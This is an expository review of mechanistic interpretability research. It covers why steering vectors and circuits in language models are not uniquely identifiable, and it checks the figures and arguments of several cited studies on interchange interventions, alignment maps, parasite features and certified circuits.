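*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a steering vector's effect on the output does not uniquely determine the vector. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers use only 2h₁ + h₂. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 2) to the activation raises this quantity by 2, although the two vectors are perpendicular. Adding (1, −2) has no effect, so any multiple of it can be added to a steering vector without changing the output. In a real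 network, a small change v to the activation changes the scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect.

The argument has two gaps when applied to real networks. J depends on the prompt, so a component that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another. And because a language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, every direction may have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that at least one direction has none. As evidence, they report that activations vary appreciably in only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in 116 to 139 of the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But adding a vector along a direction in which activations vary little can still have a strong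 effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

The ambiguity also depends on what a researcher can observe. In the two-coordinate example, a researcher with access to the network could change each coordinate separately and find that the later layers respond to 2h₁ + h₂. They could also measure how activations differ between polite and rude prompts. Each measurement gives a well-defined direction, and the two directions may differ. A researcher who sees only the output cannot tell which of the many effective vectors resembles the change that the network makes by itself.

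### Perpendicular changes in Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on the same two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts at the middle layer. They then added random vectors perpendicular to v and used classifiers to score the trait in the responses to 100 new prompts. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

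They also compared v with a vector from another method, which uses the main direction of variation in the activations for the same prompts. In addition, they measured how much the perpendicular vectors changed the next-token scores.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in trait score from a perpendicular vector (Cohen's d) | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Cosine between the vectors from the two methods | −0.54 to 0.32 | −0.32 to 0.27 |
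| Largest difference in trait score between those vectors (Cohen's d) | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Shift in next-token scores from a perpendicular vector, relative to the shift from v | 54–84% | 85–105% |

The small changes in trait scores support the claim that many different vectors steer a trait about equally well. With 100 independent responses in each condition, chance alone would produce an average d of about 0.11. But the perturbations in this test had length 1, and the formula for v does not fix its length. If v was long, the test barely changed its direction, because adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for a vector of length 1.

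The perpendicular vectors do affect the later layers, because adding them changed the next-token scores in ways that the trait classifiers did not detect. The added vector was as long as v, and on Qwen it moved the scores about as far as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the shift was 27–53% smaller than the distance between the effects of v and of a random vector of the same length. Geometry explains part of that gap. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v, so the distance between the two is about √2 times the length of v. If every direction affected the scores equally, the shift would therefore be about 29% smaller than the distance between the two effects, and on Qwen it was 27–33% smaller.

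The comparison between methods is also hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the two methods' vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects (d = 0.19). If only the component along v mattered, the other vector should have pushed sentiment the opposite way. Either its perpendicular component had a strong effect, unlike the random perpendicular components, or neither vector changed sentiment much. Comparing text steered with each vector to unsteered text, using the same classifiers, would distinguish these possibilities.

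Some results exceed the paper's threshold. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 perpendicular directions for each trait, the average d for sentiment was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. In a test with several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally reduce d, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

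Venkatesh and Kurapath draw two conclusions, which need different evidence. The first is that steering works, which a developer can check by comparing steered with unsteered text, whichever effective vector they use. The second is that a successful steering vector does not locate a concept in the network. This conclusion does not require flawless experiments, because the two-coordinate example shows that steering can succeed with perpendicular vectors. A claim about a concept's location therefore needs evidence besides the output.

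### Whether extracted directions agree

One source of such evidence is whether different data produce the same direction. Sampling error is the easiest cause of disagreement to control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors from random subsets of prompt pairs in 36 datasets and compared them with a vector from 500 pairs. In most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Two separate samples of 100 pairs would agree less with each other, since each has its own error. If sampling error were the only cause of disagreement, two vectors that each had a cosine of 0.9 with the 500-pair vector would have a cosine of roughly 0.8 with each other.

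A high cosine may also reflect something other than the concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) used recordings of ten speakers to extract directions for emotions from a speech model, computing each direction separately from two halves of the speakers. The "angry" directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". For "happy" the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Only "sad" was clearly distinct, with a cosine between halves 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same voices for both.

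These leads also separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. This is useful because a researcher can compute the leads before generating any speech, but the result comes from only a handful of emotions in one model.

Agreement between datasets is less informative about steering without such a baseline. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer, and extracted them using prompts with several kinds of cue. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the vector for another cue did not align with them. The smaller models showed no consistent alignment across cues. Of these models, only Gemma-3 12B responded to steering, which is consistent with a link between shared directions and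 successful steering. In Qwen-3.5 9B, however, steering had no effect even though vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64. The cue comparison also used vectors from layers as far apart as 12 and 41, where the same direction may not have the same meaning.

Conversely, steering at different layers can produce similar results. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a separate steering vector for each layer of a model to improve its reasoning, and the vectors performed similarly.

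*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the average shift that each steering vector caused in the final layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For vectors added before the last layer, the shifts had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75 but formed two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. The shift from steering at the last layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 with the rest. The paper concludes that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms, so a researcher could not infer from similar performance which mechanism a vector uses.

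A weaker claim is that a vector has the same effect on every prompt, which can be tested using outputs alone. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes embedding the steered and unsteered responses to each instruction, subtracting one embedding from the other, and averaging the cosine similarities between the differences for different instructions. A high average means that the vector shifts the meaning of the responses in a consistent direction. Two perpendicular vectors could have the same effect and both pass this test.

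## Algorithms and circuits located inside a network

A mechanistic explanation specifies both an algorithm and the parts of a network that carry it out, whereas a steering vector can change the network's behaviour without revealing how the network produces it. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to look for a mechanistic explanation. A researcher can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own and then work out what each part computes. Alternatively, the researcher can start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. If the variables are present and respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

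### Circuit error and interchange interventions

The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it using two hidden nodes, P and Q. P is 1 if at least one input is 1, Q is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. A third node, R, has no effect on the output.

Circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full network. The circuit {P, Q} has an error of 0. The circuit {P} outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. It differs from the full network only when both inputs are 1, so its error is 1/4.

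The usual measure for the other route is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of the node that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, but overwrites the node's activation with the recorded one. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, replacing the variable's value for the base with its value for the source. IIA is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

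Suppose the variable is "both inputs are 1", the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1). The swap changes the algorithm's output from 1 to 0, and swapping node Q does the same in the network. The two outputs match on all 16 pairs, so node Q has an IIA of 1. Swapping node R never changes the network's output, but the algorithm's output also stays the same in 11 of the 16 pairs, so node R still has an IIA of 0.69.

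### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on XOR with two hidden layers of three nodes each, small enough to test every possible circuit. In one of them, 85 circuits had zero error. The researchers then looked for ways to read each node in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates' values matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for ways to map them onto the network. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

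Another network of the same shape helps to explain the large number of readings. Its first-layer nodes are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A node means "neither input is 1" if a researcher counts only the highest level of activity as "on", but "not both" if the researcher counts the top two levels. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit, and the first node means "not both" in twelve of them and "neither" in the other twelve.

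Some of these readings hardly differ. In one, a second-layer node computes "not both, or neither", while in another it copies "not both". Whenever neither input is 1, it is also true that not both are, so the two gates have the same value for every input. They differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, a combination that a researcher could create by intervening but that the network never produces by itself. The count of circuits also includes near-duplicates. In the earlier example, {P, Q} and {P, Q, R} both have an error of 0 and differ only by an idle node. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But more than one algorithm also passed the stricter test. When the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR on the second network, four had mappings with a perfect IIA.

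The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five nodes each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit medians are also underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

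When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three nodes per hidden layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear trend. A likely reason for the fall is that a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Large language models have far more components but also perform far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy networks which effect would dominate.

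The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers have at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. In the small networks, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

### A map that can match any algorithm

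In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many nodes. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and then convert them all back into activations. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains the map to maximize IIA and usually restricts it to rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test has no content. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

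- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and nodes to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, carrying out the algorithm in place of the network. Because each activation belongs to only one input, the map can identify the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates into whichever activation produces the output the algorithm requires. Unused activations are always available for this, because the inputs are countable and the activations are not.

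The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also aligned an algorithm with networks that could not. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the bar, and Ben gave the mango to", where the answer is "Anna". The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. It could be aligned even with Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. With a sufficiently complex map, randomly initialised Pythia models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

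The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. In another task, a network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. One candidate algorithm copied the first vector before computing the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used.

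Restricting the map makes it possible for the test to fail. For Pythia-410M, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while that of an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. On the vector task, linear maps found the two equality variables much less reliably in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps found them in every layer. A claim about where a variable is located in the network can therefore depend on the kind of map.

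Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store variables linearly, but some networks seem to store certain variables nonlinearly. A linear map could miss such a variable, while a more flexible map could appear to reveal a variable that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust the linear result for Pythia but say they cannot formally justify this preference. The linear map also sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy.

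Testing on unfamiliar inputs is another way to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, IIA was low. The map had apparently relied on particular names instead of a general representation of their order.

### Spurious matches with linear maps

Even a linear map can produce a misleading match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything else.

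Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another coordinate controls the verb, which is plural when that coordinate is positive. It is −0.5 for both subjects, so the model correctly chooses "is". The activations for "man" and "woman" are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). A researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees and copies the component along the diagonal from "woman" to "man". This adds (1, 1) to the activation for "man" and gives (0, 0.5), so the model now chooses "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5) and "is". On pairs of opposite gender, the results match what one would expect if the model used plural verbs for women, although the gender neuron has no influence on the verb.

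The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, even though the network does not connect the two. The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can create this link if the inputs form sufficiently distinct groups and the output responds predictably to the second direction. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

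They found the same problem in pretrained models. For Pythia-1B, they trained a map consisting of a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. With this map, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. The effect was weaker with rotations alone.

A more plausible target was the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry but 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues could not find this variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible map. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. With random digits, 45% of such sums need a carry, so losing the carry should have lowered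 accuracy far more.

This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on the subspace, but not conclusive, because other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The subspace may also play a small part, because removing random subspaces left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The researchers could also use the same distinction between sums to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is another sign that the match is spurious.

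They also found that, for both spurious variables, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could coincide. Perpendicular directions are therefore a useful warning sign of a parasite feature, but the definition requires causal independence rather than perpendicularity. Sutter and colleagues leave this condition informal because causal independence is hard to define in a deep network.

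### Circuits in pretrained language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, so they score the model's edges, the connections between its components, and keep the highest-scoring ones. An edge's score is how much the output changes when that edge carries the signal from an altered prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the scores at once. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the original and altered prompts.

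Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the resulting circuits vary. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. For the EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would still reduce the standard error to about a tenth of the standard deviation. Edges with strong effects should therefore stay in the circuit, while edges near the cutoff can easily enter or leave it.

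One study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When the prompts were resampled with replacement, the average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.799, though this average leaves out one of the tasks. The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

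The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. The researchers compared seven combinations of settings, using the most typical circuit as the reference. The reference circuit had 28 edges and an error of 0.19. Five other combinations gave circuits with an error of 0.20, but their overlap with the reference ranged from 0.086 to 0.571.

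The lowest value came from a ten-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 28-edge reference (3/(10 + 28 − 3) = 0.086). Some of this disagreement is due to size, since a ten-edge circuit could have an overlap of at most 10/28 = 0.36 with the reference. Still, seven of its ten edges were missing from the reference.

These circuits have similar errors, so they could be equally good explanations or equally uninformative. On the task with names, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. With so few edges intact, the network may behave almost as it would with none. Comparing these circuits with an empty circuit would show whether they explain anything. The study's lowest overlap, 0.071 on the same task, is therefore weak evidence of competing good explanations.

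Méloux and colleagues say this instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from small samples or poor gradient estimates.

### More consistent scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a better estimate. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient, which can rank edges in the wrong order. Suppose the input moves from one prompt to the other in two equal steps, and consider two edges:

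| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect on output | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 3, then 1 | 2, then 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Edge 2 | 2, then 2 | 1.25, then 1.25 | 5 | 5 |

Edge 1 has the larger effect because its activation changes mostly while the gradient is high, but EAP-IG ranks edge 2 first. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the change by the gradient at each step and then adds the results, which gives the correct scores of 6 for edge 1 and 5 for edge 2.

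Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scoring rule ranks edges by the size of their effects when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The theorem does not cover contributions that interact, and it does not guarantee that a new sample will give the same circuit. The evidence that CEAP's circuits are more stable than EAP-IG's comes from experiments with four models and three tasks. The circuits CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much.

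Even with better scoring, circuits still varied with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Models trained to have fewer active weights also used different circuits for different templates. Their circuits overlapped more across templates, but the overlap between unrelated tasks rose too, so it is unclear whether the models had merged their methods for different templates or just reused more components.

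These results seem to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. A likely explanation is that the earlier study averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit. Averaging over a similar mixture of templates can produce a similar circuit each time, even if no single prompt uses all of it.

Wu and colleagues also show that a good circuit can score very badly on a single prompt. A common measure, unfaithfulness, is the absolute value of 1 − c/m, where c and m are the changes in output that the circuit and the full model produce when the prompt changes. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In their data, extreme values usually occurred when m was close to zero.

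### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about changes to the data. Their procedure runs any circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples. In their default setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of being deleted. The procedure certifies a component as part of the circuit if the method selects it for more than 95% of subsets, or as outside it if the method excludes it for more than 95%. It treats any other component as undecided and omits it. Anani and colleagues estimate these percentages from 1,000 subsets and report 99.9% confidence.

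The guarantee depends on the deletion rate. If someone adds, removes or replaces one example, 60% of the random subsets will not contain the affected example and so will not change. The share of subsets for which the method selects a given component can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points. A component selected for more than 95% of subsets will still be selected for more than 55%, a majority. Two changes could affect 1 − 0.6² = 64% of subsets, so the default guarantee covers only one change. Higher deletion rates can cover more changes but leave the method with less data.

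The calculation above guarantees that no component will switch from certified inside to certified outside. Anani and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the decision about a certified component will not change, but the calculation does not support it. Suppose a method always selects a component unless one particular new example is present. Adding that example lowers the share from 100% to 60%, which makes the component undecided.

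In GPT-2 small, certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits on three tasks while using 38–75% fewer edges. The accuracy gains that the researchers emphasise for image models are a poor measure of how well a circuit explains the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit was specific to one class and was tested only on images from that class, so a circuit that always named its own class would score 100%. The difference in accuracy also means that the circuits disagree with the network on at least 87% of the photographs, a very high circuit error.

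Neither remedy guarantees a unique explanation. If two components are interchangeable and the method always breaks the tie in favour of the first, the first will pass certification every time.

### Whether several explanations are a problem

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate on this point, in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that explanations from distributed alignment search still allow prediction and manipulation. Méloux and colleagues also give a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions.

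The comparison with physics is only partly apt, because the two formulations predict the same result for every experiment, whereas two circuits with zero error can predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried. Trying it could show that one of the circuits is wrong. The pragmatic reply is more convincing when a researcher has tested the explanation for its intended use. The spurious carry variable in Llama is good enough for changing 91 to 81, but deleting it would not stop the model from carrying.

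*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that claims should not go beyond the kind of causal evidence behind them. Reading the carry variable's value from the activations shows only that the information is present. A successful swap shows that changing the activations can control the answer, at least on the sums tested. To claim that the model needs the subspace, a researcher has to remove it and see addition fail. To claim that the model normally carries this way, the researcher also needs evidence that natural changes in activation between sums have the same effect as the swap.

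Even for a claim about control, researchers have to specify the prompts to which it applies. In one case, Wu, Tonin and Cevher took a circuit for encouraging plural verbs from one prompt and applied it to another, and the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.
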